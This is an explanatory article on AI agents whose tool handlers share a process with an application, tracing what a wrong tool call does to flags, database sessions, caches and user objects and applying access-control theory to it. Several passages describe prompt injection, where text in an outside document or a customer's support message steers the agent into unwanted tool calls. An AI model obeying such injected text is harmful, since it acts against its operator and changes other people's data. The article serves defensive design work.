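# Agents with Direct Access to Application State: What a Model Can Change When Its Tools Share a Process with the App

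## How an agent's tools come to share a process with an application

A language model on its own produces only text. To let it do more, developers wrap it in an agent, a program in which the model chooses actions in a loop and sees their results. The model chooses from a list of tools, which are functions it can ask the agent program to run. For each tool, the model sees only a name, a short description and an input schema, which formally specifies the function's arguments. Each tool also has a handler, the ordinary code that runs when the model calls the tool.

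A handler can run far from the software it acts on, for instance when it sends a request to a web service in another data centre, but several toolkits let a developer put handlers inside the application itself. There they can directly access the application's live data, or application state. This includes feature flags (values that the program reads at run time to switch a behaviour on or off), caches, the record of who is logged in, and the database session, which is the object a program uses to read and write a database under one database identity and usually in one transaction.

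Most of these toolkits follow the Model Context Protocol, or MCP, a standard by which agent programs find and call tools. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, introduced it in November 2024. By July 2026 the Model Context Protocol (2026) project counted close to half a billion downloads a month of its main software kits. This figure doesn't count users, because automated builds download the same kit repeatedly, but it is large enough to make MCP's vocabulary the natural one to use.

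### A shop with a support agent

An online shop might serve 200 requests a second from 4 worker processes, which are running copies of the same program. Each handles about 50 requests a second if the load spreads evenly. The shop has 40 on/off feature flags and 50,000 customer rows in its database. Its staff use a support agent that reads customers' messages and has two tools. The agent can use `set_flag(name, value)` to switch off a payment option that has stopped working, for example, and `update_customer(id, fields)` to correct a delivery address. Both are in-process tools, meaning that their handlers run in the same operating-system process as the shop and share its memory. The agent program also runs there, in whichever worker handles the staff member's request, but the model runs on its provider's machines.

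The shop is invented and its numbers are round, but there is nothing exotic about the two tools.

### One tool call, step by step

Suppose a staff member types that customer 1182 has moved and gives the new address. The agent program sends this message to the model with the list of tools. In the *Tools* section of the Model Context Protocol standard (2026), each tool's entry includes a name, a description and an `inputSchema`.

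The model replies with a structured request instead of prose. The request contains the name `update_customer` and a JSON object (JSON is a plain-text format for nested data) with two arguments, the number 1182 and a `fields` object that holds the address. In the format described in Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, the request also has an identifier so that the agent program can later match the result to it. Nothing in the shop has changed yet. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states, "The model never runs anything on its own." In *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* (Adam, Lu and colleagues, 2026), an interpreter inside the agent program reads the model's output and makes the call. The interpreter is regular, deterministic software, so any control over the call has to be in ordinary code.

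The next step is to check the arguments against the schema. In *EffGen* (2026), a framework for agents built on small models, this check covers required fields, types and constraints. MCP requires servers to validate all tool inputs, and in Anthropic's toolkit the handler receives its arguments only after validation. If the check fails, the agent can get another try. In an example from the Agentic AI Foundation, the FastMCP toolkit checks the arguments before any of the ledger's code runs and returns any failure to the agent program for correction.

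A careful developer can write a schema for `set_flag` that lists the 40 flag names and the two permitted values, so that only 80 pairs of arguments pass this check. The schema can't specify which of those pairs is appropriate at a given moment. If a less careful developer declares only that `name` is text, any string reaches the handler. The check on the other tool is looser still, because it confirms only that `fields` is an object unless someone lists the permitted keys.

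The handler then writes the address to the database and returns a short text, such as "customer 1182 updated". The agent program adds this text to the conversation and sends the whole conversation to the model again. The model may now request another tool or write its final answer, which ends the loop. If the handler crashes, the loop can continue because Anthropic's toolkit catches the exception and passes it to the model as an error result. The model can then retry, pick a different tool or explain the failure.

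The model receives the schema and the result but never the handler's code, so it can't tell from its input whether the handler does more than its description states. Adam and colleagues give the example of a file-writing tool whose handler also sends usage figures to a metrics service, though the description mentions only the file.

### What one process shares

A process is a running instance of a program. The operating system gives each process its own virtual memory, a private range of addresses, so an address in one process does not refer to the same memory in another. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) counts open files and network ports as part of the same private context, and gives the example of several programs that a user starts from one script, none of which can access the others' memory. When a process exits, its memory is lost, but anything it wrote to files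 remains. *Quine* (2026), a design for agents as operating-system processes, adopts this division directly.

Code running in the same process shares memory. In the languages developers mostly use to write agents, such as Python and JavaScript, variables hold references to objects in that memory. If two functions have a reference to the same object and one changes it, the other gets the changed value the next time it reads the object, without any message passing between them.

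An agent program gets into an application's process by the most ordinary route in software, which is that somebody imports it. Agent frameworks are libraries, as *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026) points out, and it is the developer who supplies the surrounding application and decides what privileges the resulting program holds. Once the import is in place, a handler is one more function among the application's functions. Here is a sketch of the shop's two tools in Python, in the style of Anthropic's toolkit:

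```python
flags = load_flags()                    # one object in each worker

@tool("set_flag", "Turn a shop feature on or off",
      {"name": str, "value": bool})
async def set_flag(args):
    flags.set(args["name"], args["value"])
    return text("done")

def customer_tool(session):             # the shop passes in its session
    @tool("update_customer", "Correct a customer's details",
          {"id": int, "fields": dict})
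    async def update_customer(args):
        session.update("customers", args["id"], args["fields"])
        return text("done")
    return update_customer
```

The `set_flag` handler refers by name to `flags`, a global variable available throughout the file, and the rest of the shop reads the same object. An example on Mintlify, a documentation host, has the same structure. One tool appends items to a store that the application created, and another lists them.

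`update_customer` gets its session through a closure. A closure is a function that keeps access to the variables that were in scope where it was defined, so the handler can still use `session` after `customer_tool` has returned. The session does not appear in the schema, so the model receives no information about it.

Frameworks can also pass an application's objects to tools. AnthusAI's *plexus.cli.procedure.mcp_transport* module contains a small tool server that runs inside the application and accepts a dictionary of context when the application creates it. This arrangement is attractive because a developer can write a new tool without thinking about where its objects come from, but for the same reason it is easy to lose track of them.

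However a tool gets its reference, it has access to the whole object. `set_flag` needs to write only one value, but it has a reference to the object that contains all 40.

### The other places a handler can run

A developer who does not want the handler in the application's process has two usual alternatives. Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) specifies that messages mean the same thing however they are sent, so MCP treats the two alike.

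The handler can run in a child process on the same machine. With this method, called the stdio transport, the agent program launches the tool server, writes each message as a line of JSON to the server's standard input, and reads the replies from its standard output. If the server exits unexpectedly, the calls in progress are lost, and under the Model Context Protocol the agent program should restart the server. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends this transport for file access and developer tools because it separates the two programs and needs no network configuration. The handler can instead run in a remote server, an independent process that agent programs reach over HTTP and that may serve many of them at once.

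Neither of the standard's two transports covers in-process tools, but implementers may add their own. Toolkits that run handlers in the application typically replace the pipe or the network with a direct function call. The vocabulary is not settled. *MCP Server Architecture Patterns for LLM-Integrated Applications* (Rodrigues and Vas, 2026) describes stdio as "local in-process communication", but a stdio server is a separate process with its own memory on the same machine. Readers therefore have to check whether a "local" tool runs inside the application or only on the same machine.

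The difference matters because only text crosses a pipe or a network, and a live database session can't be sent as text. If the shop moved `update_customer` to a child process, the handler would have to open its own database connection with its own credentials. To keep a transaction open between calls, it would have to follow the standard's advice for stateful tools by returning an identifier, having the model send it back with the next call, and using it to look up the transaction. `set_flag` would stop working, because the child process would set the variable only in its own memory, which no customer's request reads. To make it work, the shop would need to give the child a way to change the value the workers use, such as an administrative address to which it could send the new value or a shared store from which the workers read.

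### Why developers put handlers in the application

The stated reasons for running tools in the application's process are similar across toolkits: speed, simpler deployment, easier debugging and direct access to state.

Speed is the only reason for sharing a process that anyone has measured, and it is weaker than one might expect. Rodrigues and Vas timed the overhead that the transport adds to each call. Within one machine, the median was 0.01 milliseconds over stdio and 0.39 milliseconds over HTTP. For a server on another host, they modelled an overhead of about 30 milliseconds. Twenty calls to a child process over stdio would therefore add about 0.2 milliseconds to a task, which nobody would notice because a single reply from a large model commonly takes hundreds of milliseconds or several seconds. In October 2026, Rodrigues and Vas withdrew a different analysis from the same paper because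 they could not trace its numbers to production records. The transport timings are unchanged and the code is public, but it seems wise to trust the timings only to an order of magnitude.

*IndustriConnect* (2026), which connects agents to industrial equipment, provides a second measurement. The pipe and the JSON made up most of the overhead, but mainly because the simulated equipment answered in under a millisecond, and whole tasks that spanned several protocols still had a median of about 7 milliseconds. The paper suggests that HTTP would be faster in production, whereas in Rodrigues and Vas's figures HTTP is about forty times slower than the pipe. That disagreement is unresolved, but it concerns fractions of a millisecond. A tool that moves a lot of data would take longer, since all of it has to be converted to JSON and back, and a remote server adds a real delay if an agent calls it often.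 For tools like the shop's, speed is a weak reason to prefer the application's process to a child process.

The benefits for deployment and debugging are harder to measure. With one process, there is only one program to ship, start and monitor, and a developer can trace a fault from the handler directly into the application's code. MCP-Go's *In-Process Transport* lists desktop applications with plugins, testing frameworks and game engines among the uses. For a game engine, it would be odd to require every player to run a second server. Other tooling can provide much of the same convenience.

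The remaining reason, access to state, seems to be the main one. An in-process handler can reach the shop's flags in one line, while a separate process needs an interface that somebody has to design, build and maintain. Anthropic reports that the vast majority of tool use on its platform consists of developers' own tools that call into application-specific logic, which is some indirect evidence of demand. But developers can run their tools anywhere, so we can't tell from this how many of the handlers run in the application's process, and public counts are hard to find.

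### Fixed tools, code-evaluating tools and bad calls

The shop's two tools are fixed tools, meaning that the developer wrote each handler in advance and the model supplies only arguments. A code-evaluating tool instead runs code that the model writes. Tools that execute shell commands are a familiar example, and Adam and colleagues note that some agent programs have the model write its tool calls as small Python or JavaScript programs. Where these tools run also varies. Anthropic runs its `code_execution` tool on its own servers, while the developer's application determines where Anthropic's `bash` tool runs.

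The line between the two kinds is not always clear. `execute_sql`, a sample tool in the MCP standard, takes a database query as a string. Its handler is written in advance, like a fixed tool's, but the query is itself a small program, so the tool evaluates code in the database. A fair test is whether a tool's arguments can express an operation that the developer never listed, which those of `set_flag` cannot.

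Tool calls go wrong for two reasons. The model may make a mistake, such as confusing two customers with the same surname or picking the wrong flag out of several with similar names. Calls that are harmless individually can also cause harm in combination. Adam and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to copy a configuration file into a new project and later to publish the project. The file contains a private key, so publishing the project leaks it. They observed that this can happen with Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small model from late 2025.

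The other reason is prompt injection, in which text the model reads steers it to act against its user's or operator's wishes. *Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026), which describes a runtime for agents that developers embed in applications, gives the example of an outside document containing an instruction to ignore the model's earlier instructions. The shop's agent reads customers' messages, so anyone who can write to support can send text to the model.

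Inside the handler, a call the model makes by mistake looks the same as one caused by injected text. `update_customer` receives an `id` and some `fields`, and neither shows whether they came from a sensible request, the model's confusion or a stranger's text. The targets tend to differ, because an attacker can aim for the call that benefits him most, while a mistaken call depends on what the model happened to confuse.

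In either case, the blast radius is everything that a wrong or hostile tool call can change, for whom, and for how long. It is hard to judge from the call's arguments. A wrong address for customer 1182 would seem to affect one row and one person until somebody corrects it. A wrong `set_flag` call contains only a name and a true or false value, so finding out whom it affects means following that value into the running shop.

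## Tracing one write: what a flag, a session or a cache entry affects

Suppose gift cards stop working at the shop and a staff member asks the agent to switch them off. The model confuses two similar flag names and calls `set_flag` with `card_payments` and `false`. Both arguments are valid, so the call succeeds and the model receives "done". Where the shop stores the flag's value determines how many customers can no longer pay by card.

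We can work out what a write affects from the documentation of the shop's components, which specifies how a web server, a database library or a flag library behaves after a write. Tracing a write this way proves that an outcome is possible in a program with the shop's structure. It doesn't measure how often models make such calls or how many real applications have that structure.

### A flag in one worker's memory

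In Gunicorn, a widely used web server for Python programs, each worker handles requests independently, according to Gunicorn's *Design*. DjangoTricks' *Understanding Memory Usage in Django Webserver Workers* (2026) explains that in Django, a Python framework for websites, each worker has its own copy of global objects like the shop's `flags`, which normally lasts until that worker restarts. The article's example is a page that adds the current time to a global list on every visit. The list grows as the visitor refreshes the page, but its contents depend on which worker answers.

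The agent's call therefore switches off card payments in one worker, which handles 50 requests a second, while the other three continue to accept cards. If someone corrects the flag after 90 seconds, the affected worker has handled 50 × 90 = 4,500 requests. Fewer of those requests went wrong, because only the ones that read the flag, mostly at the checkout, behave differently.

A change that affects a quarter of requests can still affect most customers. If each request goes to a random worker, a customer whose checkout takes five requests has a (3/4)⁵ chance, or about 24%, of missing the affected worker. The other 76% of these customers get at least one page from it. They might see the card option disappear on one page and return on the next, which would make their complaints hard to understand.

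The disagreement between workers also makes the change harder to reverse. A staff member who opens the checkout to check it has a three in four chance of reaching an unaffected worker. If she asks the agent to switch card payments back on, the agent program runs in whichever worker receives her message, so it has a one in four chance of changing the right copy. In the other three workers, the handler assigns `true` to a flag that is already true and still returns "done". She would need four attempts on average, and the results wouldn't show which one had worked.

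Restarting the workers fixes the problem, because `load_flags()` then runs again. Gunicorn also restarts a worker that crashes, so the fault might disappear before anyone finds it. An assignment in memory leaves no record unless the handler writes one. After a restart, the only evidence may be the agent's conversation, if the shop saves it.

### The same flag in a flag service

Many companies keep their flags in a separate service that every worker reads from. OpenFeature's *Flag Evaluation API* is part of an open standard for these reads. The application requests a flag by name, with a default value, and a component called a provider fetches the current value from whichever service the company uses. The API has no function for storing a new value, so the `set_flag` handler would have to call the service's own API.

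If it does, the wrong value reaches all four workers and affects 200 × 90 = 18,000 requests in 90 seconds, four times as many as before. But the mistake is easier to deal with. Any checkout page shows it, a single call reverses it, and the service can record who made the change because every change passes through it. A restart no longer helps, since each worker would fetch the wrong value again.

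The figure of 18,000 assumes that workers pick up a change immediately. Some flag libraries fetch new values from the service at intervals, which ConfigCat, a flag service, calls auto-polling. Polling delays both the mistake and the correction. If each worker polls once a minute, it uses the wrong value for either 60 or 120 seconds, depending on when its polls fall, but the average is still 90 seconds.

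A handler can also change flags that come from a service. OpenFeature recommends that its interface be a single global object in the program, and this object has a function that replaces the default provider. A handler that calls this function changes the source of all 40 flags in its worker, except any that the shop has tied to their own provider. If the new provider fails, the standard requires each read to return the default value written in the code. The shop would keep running on 40 defaults that may be years old. The standard also recommends logging an error in this case, so there should be some sign of the failure.

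Developers can also place an in-memory provider in front of the service. In Datadog's *Local Flag Overrides with the Multi-Provider Pattern*, the program checks the in-memory provider first and queries the service only if that provider has no value for the flag. Datadog advises restricting or disabling this setup in production. If the shop left it on and `set_flag` wrote to the in-memory provider, the service's control panel would still list card payments as on. Switching them off and on again in the panel would not affect the worker with the override.

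Logging may not reveal which call changed a flag. OpenFeature lets developers attach functions called hooks, but these run before and after each read of a flag. Cloudflare's *server provider* includes a hook that logs every read. The shop could use that log to find the second at which one worker's results changed from true to false, but it would have to look elsewhere for the call that changed them.

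### When a database change becomes permanent

A flag changes as soon as the handler assigns it, whereas a database change passes through several stages. SQLAlchemy is an object-relational library for Python, which means that it represents database rows as ordinary objects. In SQLAlchemy's *Session Basics*, the session is a "holding zone" for the objects a program has loaded. If the shop used it, the single `update` call in the earlier sketch would hide something like this:

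```python
customer = session.get(Customer, 1182)   # load the row as an object
customer.address = new_address           # pending: in memory only
session.flush()                          # send the change to the database
session.commit()                         # make it permanent
```

After the second line, the session has recorded a pending change, but the database has received nothing. A flush sends the change to the database inside a transaction, a group of changes that succeed or fail together. A commit makes the transaction's changes permanent and ends it, while a rollback discards them. Developers rarely write the flush themselves. By default, the session flushes before it runs a query, and a commit always flushes first, even if automatic flushing is turned off.

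SQLAlchemy's basic pattern for web applications is to create a session at the start of each request, commit at the end of any request that changes data, and then close the session. Its documentation also advises developers to keep this code outside the functions that work with particular data. This is good advice for ordinary code because all of a request's changes then succeed or fail together. But it also means that a tool handler's change becomes permanent only if a line of code unrelated to the tool commits it.

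Suppose a developer wants the agent to ask before it saves anything. Her handler assigns the new address and returns a preview of the changed record without committing. The model then asks the staff member, "Shall I save this?" Sending that question completes the request, so the shop's code commits the change. The new address is saved before the staff member reads the question, and answering "no" does not undo it.

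The same handler can fail in the opposite way with Flask-SQLAlchemy-Lite, an add-on for another web framework that closes its sessions at the end of each request. Closing a session discards any uncommitted changes, so if no other code commits, the handler returns "customer 1182 updated" and the update is then lost.

The model can't detect either problem by reading the record back. The session keeps one object per row. A second lookup in the same session therefore returns the object the handler just changed, which has the new address even if the change is never committed.

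A handler that fails can still have part of its changes committed. SQLAlchemy's recommended block commits if the code inside it succeeds and rolls back if an exception comes out of it, but Anthropic's toolkit catches a handler's exceptions before they reach the block. If the handler assigns the new street and then crashes on a malformed postcode, the block commits the new street with the old postcode. The model receives an error message, from which it would be reasonable to infer that nothing changed.

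If the database itself rejects the change, SQLAlchemy rolls back the whole transaction, including any unrelated work from the same request, and the session can't be used again until the program explicitly calls `rollback()`. One bad argument can therefore erase a note the staff member saved a moment earlier and make every later tool call in the conversation fail.

### How one row becomes 50,000

A database update normally has a condition that selects the rows to change. SQLAlchemy's documentation contains the line `update(FooBar).values(x=5)`, in an example about where to put commits. It has no condition, so it sets `x` to 5 in every row of the table. The same omission can get into a handler by way of a reasonable-looking shortcut:

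```python
change = update(Customer).values(**fields)
if customer_id:                          # Python treats 0 as false
    change = change.where(Customer.id == customer_id)
session.execute(change)
```

The developer meant to make the condition optional, perhaps so the same function could handle a bulk correction. The tool's schema requires `id` to be a whole number, so 0 passes the check. If the model fills in 0 because it couldn't find the customer's number, the program skips the condition and all 50,000 customers get the same address. The tool still returns "done" unless the handler counts the rows. With a tool that evaluates code, the model writes the query itself, so it can leave out the condition.

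Before the commit, one rollback restores all 50,000 addresses. Afterwards, the session has no copy of the old ones, so the shop needs a backup or a table of past values to restore them. But delaying the commit can hold up customers, because the PostgreSQL database locks changed rows until the transaction ends. If the agent keeps the transaction open while it waits several seconds for the model, any customer who edits her own address has to wait too.

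The `update_customer` handler needs to change a few fields, but the session it holds can also delete rows. A deletion's effect on other tables depends on settings elsewhere in the program. By default, SQLAlchemy leaves a deleted customer's orders in place and clears the field that links them to the customer. If the developer has configured a cascade, which extends a deletion to related rows, the orders are deleted too.

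### Whose identity the database receives

When a program starts, it gives SQLAlchemy a database address. The documentation's example is `postgresql+psycopg2://scott:tiger@localhost/`, in which `scott` is the user name and `tiger` is the password. Every session that uses this address logs in to the database as `scott`, no matter which staff member is typing or which customer's message the model has read.

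The shop's account must be able to change any customer's row, because the shop serves all of them. The database therefore permits changes to both customer 1128 and customer 1182, even if the staff member may handle only one of them. The shop's own code has to enforce any rule about who may change what, unless the shop sets up separate database roles or rules for individual rows. The database's log doesn't show which staff member made a change either, because it records `scott` for every change.

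### Two tool calls in one session

Models can request several tools in one reply, and an agent program may run the handlers at the same time to save time. In the earlier sketch, the handler keeps the session it received when the program created the tool, so two simultaneous calls to `update_customer` share it. SQLAlchemy does not support this, because a session represents a single transaction and only one thread or task (a unit of work that can run alongside others) should use it at a time.

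Since version 2.0, SQLAlchemy has raised an error when it detects two overlapping operations on a session. Without that check, the session can end up in an invalid state, with errors that are hard to trace and sometimes appear in the database connection itself. An error is the better outcome here, because two handlers can also interfere without their operations ever overlapping:

1. The first handler assigns a new address to customer 1182, then waits for an outside service to confirm that the address exists.
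2. The second handler assigns a new telephone number to customer 2210 and commits. The commit includes every pending change in the session, so it also saves the unconfirmed address.
3. The outside service rejects the address. The first handler calls `rollback()`, but no change is left to reverse.

If the second handler had failed instead, its rollback would have discarded the first handler's address, and the first handler could still have returned "updated". In both cases, each handler is correct when it runs alone, so tests that run one call at a time would pass.

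SQLAlchemy recommends giving each thread or task its own session. This fixes the interference, but the two changes then belong to separate transactions, so a single rollback can no longer undo both. The problem is worse if the shop creates the tool once, when the worker starts, because one session then serves every staff conversation in that worker and one person's commit can save another person's half-finished change.

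### A cache entry for the wrong customer

A cache stores the results of slow operations so the program can reuse them. In a faulty example from DjangoTricks, a report generator stores the result of its first database query under the fixed key `"data"`, in a dictionary that all requests to the worker share. Every later user receives the first user's report. The corrected version includes the user's number in the key and discards the entry after 300 seconds.

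The shop's agent has no cache tool, but a handler can write to a cache as a side effect. Suppose `update_customer` caches the changed record to make the account page load faster, but uses the key `customer` instead of `customer:1182`. The address in the database is correct, but anyone whose account page is served by that worker now sees customer 1182's name and address. This harms customer 1182 even if she didn't visit the shop that day.

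As with flags, how many requests a cache entry affects depends on where the cache is. Django's local-memory cache is private to each process, so deleting an entry in one worker leaves any copies in the other three. A contributor to Django's issue tracker worried that this would mislead developers, who expect a deleted entry to be gone. An article on the retailer Kogan's developer blog, *a smarter local memory django cache backend*, describes the result as many slightly different versions of the cache. A shared cache such as Memcached, which Django also supports, serves every worker, so a wrong entry reaches all of them and one deletion removes it. If every page reads the entry, as might happen with a delivery price, a wrong value that lasts 300 seconds can affect up to 15,000 requests in one worker's cache and 60,000 in a shared one.

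Caches are also not part of the database transaction. If a handler writes a new address to both the session and the cache, and the request then fails, the rollback removes the address from the database but not from the cache. The shop then continues to display an address that it never saved. The cache is also wrong when someone corrects a row directly in the database and the old cache entry remains.

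### The current user as an object

Django attaches a `request.user` object to every request, and permission checks use it to identify the user. An administrator's object belongs to the same class as a customer's and differs only in the values of certain attributes. If one of these, `is_superuser`, is set to true and the user is active, Django's `has_perm` method returns true for every permission.

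A handler with access to this object can therefore change the outcome of every later check in the request by setting one attribute. This can happen without an attacker. A developer might write a handler that briefly raises the staff member's rights to make a correction she couldn't make herself, then lowers them on the next line. If the correction crashes, that line never runs, but the agent's loop continues, and the remaining tool calls in the request run with an administrator's rights.

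In Django's database layer, such a change lasts only until the request ends, unless some code calls `save()` on the object. With SQLAlchemy, the change would be pending, and the commit at the end of the request would make the staff member an administrator permanently. If customers and staff share one table, a call to `update_customer` could make the change more directly by including the administrator attribute in `fields`, an argument specified so loosely that the schema would accept it.

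Cached permissions can also keep a change from taking effect. The first time Django checks a user's permissions, it stores them on the user object and reuses them for later checks. According to its documentation, this is typically fine for a single request. A request usually takes a fraction of a second, but an agent conversation can hold the same object for many minutes. If a manager withdraws a staff member's permissions during that time, the agent's checks may continue to use the old ones.

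A more confusing error occurs when the program stores the current user on an object that all requests share. DjangoTricks gives the example of an audit component that saves `request.user` as its own attribute, which leaves one user's data in place while another user's request runs. This matters little if the worker handles one request at a time, as Gunicorn's default workers do, but threaded and asynchronous workers handle several. If the model takes two seconds to reply, about 100 other requests pass through the same worker, and each one replaces the stored user. A handler that then reads the attribute acts for the user who made the most recent request, and an audit log that reads it records the wrong person, which may be worse than recording nobody.

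The damage is smaller when the application runs in a visitor's browser. Chrome for Developers' *Expose custom application states to AI agents with third-party tools* shows how a web page can offer tools to a developer's coding agent. The example tools return feature flags, application state such as `auth.user`, and database rows requested under the visitor's login. These tools only read data, but their handlers are ordinary JavaScript in the page and could also change the same objects. A changed `auth.user` would affect one person's page until it reloads, provided that the server doesn't rely on the page's copy for its checks.

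### How far each change reaches and how long it lasts

The table shows what a single wrong write does to each of the shop's objects. The last column covers only the value itself. Turning card payments back on doesn't bring back a customer who gave up, and deleting a cache entry doesn't remove an address from a stranger's screen.

| What the handler changes | Who is affected | How long it lasts | Is there a record? | Can someone undo it? |
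|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag in one worker's memory | Requests to that worker, 50 a second | Until a reset in that worker or a restart | Only if the handler writes one | Yes, in the same worker or by restarting it |
| Flag in the flag service | All requests, 200 a second | Until someone changes it back | Yes, if the service keeps a history | Yes, with one call |
| Flag provider in one worker | Requests to that worker that read any of the 40 flags | Until a reset in that worker or a restart | Error messages, if the new provider fails | Yes, by restoring the provider or restarting |
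| Database rows, before the commit | Code that uses the same session, and anyone waiting for locked rows | Until a commit, a rollback or the session's closing | Rarely | Yes, along with everything else in the transaction |
| Database rows, after the commit | Anyone whose data is in the rows, from 1 customer to 50,000 | Indefinitely | If the database logs changes, under the shop's account | Only from a backup or a table of past values |
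| Cache entry in one worker | Users of that worker whose pages read the entry | Until it expires, a later write replaces it or the worker restarts | Only if the handler writes one | Yes, by deleting it in that worker |
| Entry in a shared cache | Users of any worker whose pages read the entry | Until it expires, a later write replaces it or the cache restarts | Only if the handler writes one | Yes, by deleting it once |
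| Current user, in memory | Everyone whose data the later tool calls can reach | Until the request ends, or longer on a shared object | Possibly under the wrong name | Yes, but not what the later calls did |
| Current user, saved to the database | The same, in every later request by that user | Indefinitely | As for other database rows | Yes, but not what the later calls did |

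## Access-control theory: what a permission check can stop inside one process

The obvious response to these failures is to add a permission check to each tool. Most of the theory on what such a check can stop is about fifty years old and comes from work on time-sharing computers, where many users ran programs on one machine and some should have had less power over it than others.

### Counting what a tool can change

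A tool's authority is the set of changes it can cause, directly or through the objects it can reach, over all the arguments it accepts. If an app has 40 on/off flags and each call to `set_flag` changes at most one, a single call can turn the current configuration into any of 40 others. By calling the tool repeatedly, the agent can reach any of the 2⁴⁰ (about 1.1 trillion) configurations in at most 40 calls. If the handler accepts only three flags, the agent can reach 2³ = 8 configurations.

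These counts are for one copy of the flags. If each of the four workers has its own copy and the agent program can run in any of them, the shop as a whole has 2¹⁶⁰ possible configurations, or 8⁴ = 4,096 with three permitted flags.

Allowing fewer configurations doesn't guarantee a milder worst case. If `card_payments` is one of the three permitted flags, four of the 8 configurations leave customers unable to pay by card. For `update_customer`, counting fields is more useful than counting values, because an address can be almost any text. If each customer row has 12 fields, the tool can change 600,000 fields, while a handler limited to the address and telephone number of the customer under discussion could change two.

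Authority is also broader than permission, which covers only what code may do to an object directly. A tool that may write only to the shop's cache still has authority over what customers read on their account pages. *Robust Composition* (Miller, 2006), a doctoral thesis on combining separately written programs, defines both terms informally. *Permission and Authority Revisited* (Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues, 2016) proposes formal definitions with several kinds of bounds, including topological and behavioural ones. Roughly, a topological bound follows every reference that code could use, while a behavioural bound also considers what the code does with those references. The `set_flag` handler can do anything the `flags` object allows under the topological bound, but only set a flag that the model names under the behavioural one.

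### The reference monitor

The standard model of a permission check comes from Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, the report of an expert panel for the US Air Force. The Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer and write programs on it. The panel assumed that one of them might be malicious and already have a legitimate account. It proposed a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what that program's user may do. The mechanism has to meet three requirements:

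- Nobody can tamper with it.
- Every reference goes through it.
- It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

Anderson adds that any program exempt from the check becomes part of the security apparatus, so it must also be tamper-proof and small. GCOS III, a Honeywell operating system, did not meet this requirement because most of it ran with memory checks suspended and its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were far too many to analyse. Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) calls the requirement to check every access "complete mediation". It also warns against reusing the result of an earlier check. Such reuse can let a long agent conversation in Django continue with permissions that a manager has withdrawn.

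Suppose the shop's developer adds this check to the `set_flag` handler:

```python
ALLOWED = {"card_payments", "gift_cards", "bank_transfer"}

if args["name"] not in ALLOWED:
    return text("not permitted")
```

This check fails as a reference monitor for all the code in the process, because other functions can call `flags.set` directly and any of them can add a name to `ALLOWED`. The check is short enough to test, but it works only if no other code in the process interferes with it, including all of the shop's code and every library the shop imports.

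The same check is much more effective against a model that can supply only arguments, because the handler is the model's only route to the flags and no argument to `set_flag` can change `ALLOWED`. The check is therefore a security boundary against the model, though not against the shop's own code.

### Why the operating system can't judge a write to memory

The operating system is outside the process, so the shop's code can't easily tamper with it. But as the textbook chapter *Access Control Fundamentals* explains, an operating system authorises requests, such as a system call to read a file or write to a network socket. Assigning a value to a variable involves no such request. The processor stores the value, and the hardware checks only whether the process may write to that address.

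Saltzer and Schroeder describe a simple version of this hardware. A register contains the lowest address a program may use and the number of locations after it, and the program has full access to that range. Modern processors divide memory into pages with separate permissions, but the shop must be able to write to the page that contains its flags. When the handler sets `card_payments` to `false`, the processor executes the same instruction whether the payment company is down or the model has confused two names.

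A database change involves a system call, because the shop sends it over a network connection. The operating system can block the whole connection, which would stop the shop from working, but it doesn't interpret the bytes. The database can check which table and row the change affects, but it checks the permissions of `scott`, the account the shop uses for everyone.

### With a fixed tool, only the arguments enter the process

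Anderson was pessimistic about the security of existing machines but made an exception for systems that only answered queries. Such a system could be secure if it checked every reference to the data and its users could not write programs with it. The remaining risk was that someone might have built a hidden way around the checks into the system.

A fixed tool puts the model in the position of those users, because the model runs outside the process and can only send arguments into it. Sharing memory between the tool's handler and the shop doesn't by itself give the model more authority. If the three-flag check works, `set_flag` can reach 8 configurations whether the handler runs inside the shop's process or on another machine.

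It matters because the handler has more authority than it needs. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least privilege is that every program should run with only the privileges its job requires, mainly to limit the damage from an accident or error. Neither of the shop's handlers follows it, because one has the whole `flags` object and the other has a whole database session.

Much of the excess is ambient authority, which code has because of where it runs rather than because someone granted it for the task. `set_flag` can use `flags` because the name is in scope, although nobody passed it in. The same handler could import the shop's payment module and charge a card, even though nobody decided that a flag tool should be able to do that.

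The model can use the excess when the handler has a flaw. Suppose the developer omits the check and stores each flag as an attribute of the `flags` object, which the handler changes with Python's `setattr`. `setattr` accepts any attribute name as text, including the names of the object's methods. If the model supplies the name of the method that reads flags, the handler replaces that method with `false`, and every later attempt to read a flag in that worker crashes. The same flaw in a child process with a copy of three flags would break only the child.

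A handler also shares its authority with the code it calls. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, considers a customer who runs someone else's program and wants to stop it from passing his data to anyone else. Lampson is concerned with leaks rather than unwanted changes, but two of his conditions are useful here. A confined program must keep no information between calls, which rules out global variables, and any untrusted program it calls must be confined too. `set_flag` uses a global variable and `update_customer` keeps a session, so neither meets the first condition. If `update_customer` calls a library to validate postcodes, that library runs in the same process and can reach the same objects.

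### The confused deputy

Even a handler without such a flaw can misuse its authority on someone else's behalf. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) tells a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler recorded which language features people used and wrote the statistics to a file in a system directory, so the company gave it permission to write any file in that directory. Users could also name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

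The permission check worked as designed. Hardy points out that the code for debugging output was correct when written, and became wrong only when the compiler received its licence. From then on, the compiler had authority from two sources, the user and the licence, and no way to specify which one to use for a particular file.

Hardy considers making the compiler reject certain file names, but the directory contained other sensitive files and some users had good reasons to write there. Tymshare instead added a system call that let a program choose between its two authorities. Some applications soon needed more than two. The last time he wrote down the conditions for opening a file, they contained fourteen "ands" and "ors".

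`update_customer` has the same problem. The handler receives a number, much as the compiler received a file name, and acts on it with the shop's database account, which can change any customer's record. If the model writes 1128 instead of 1182, the database allows the update and the wrong person's address changes. With prompt injection, the number may come from a customer who has no right to change anyone else's record.

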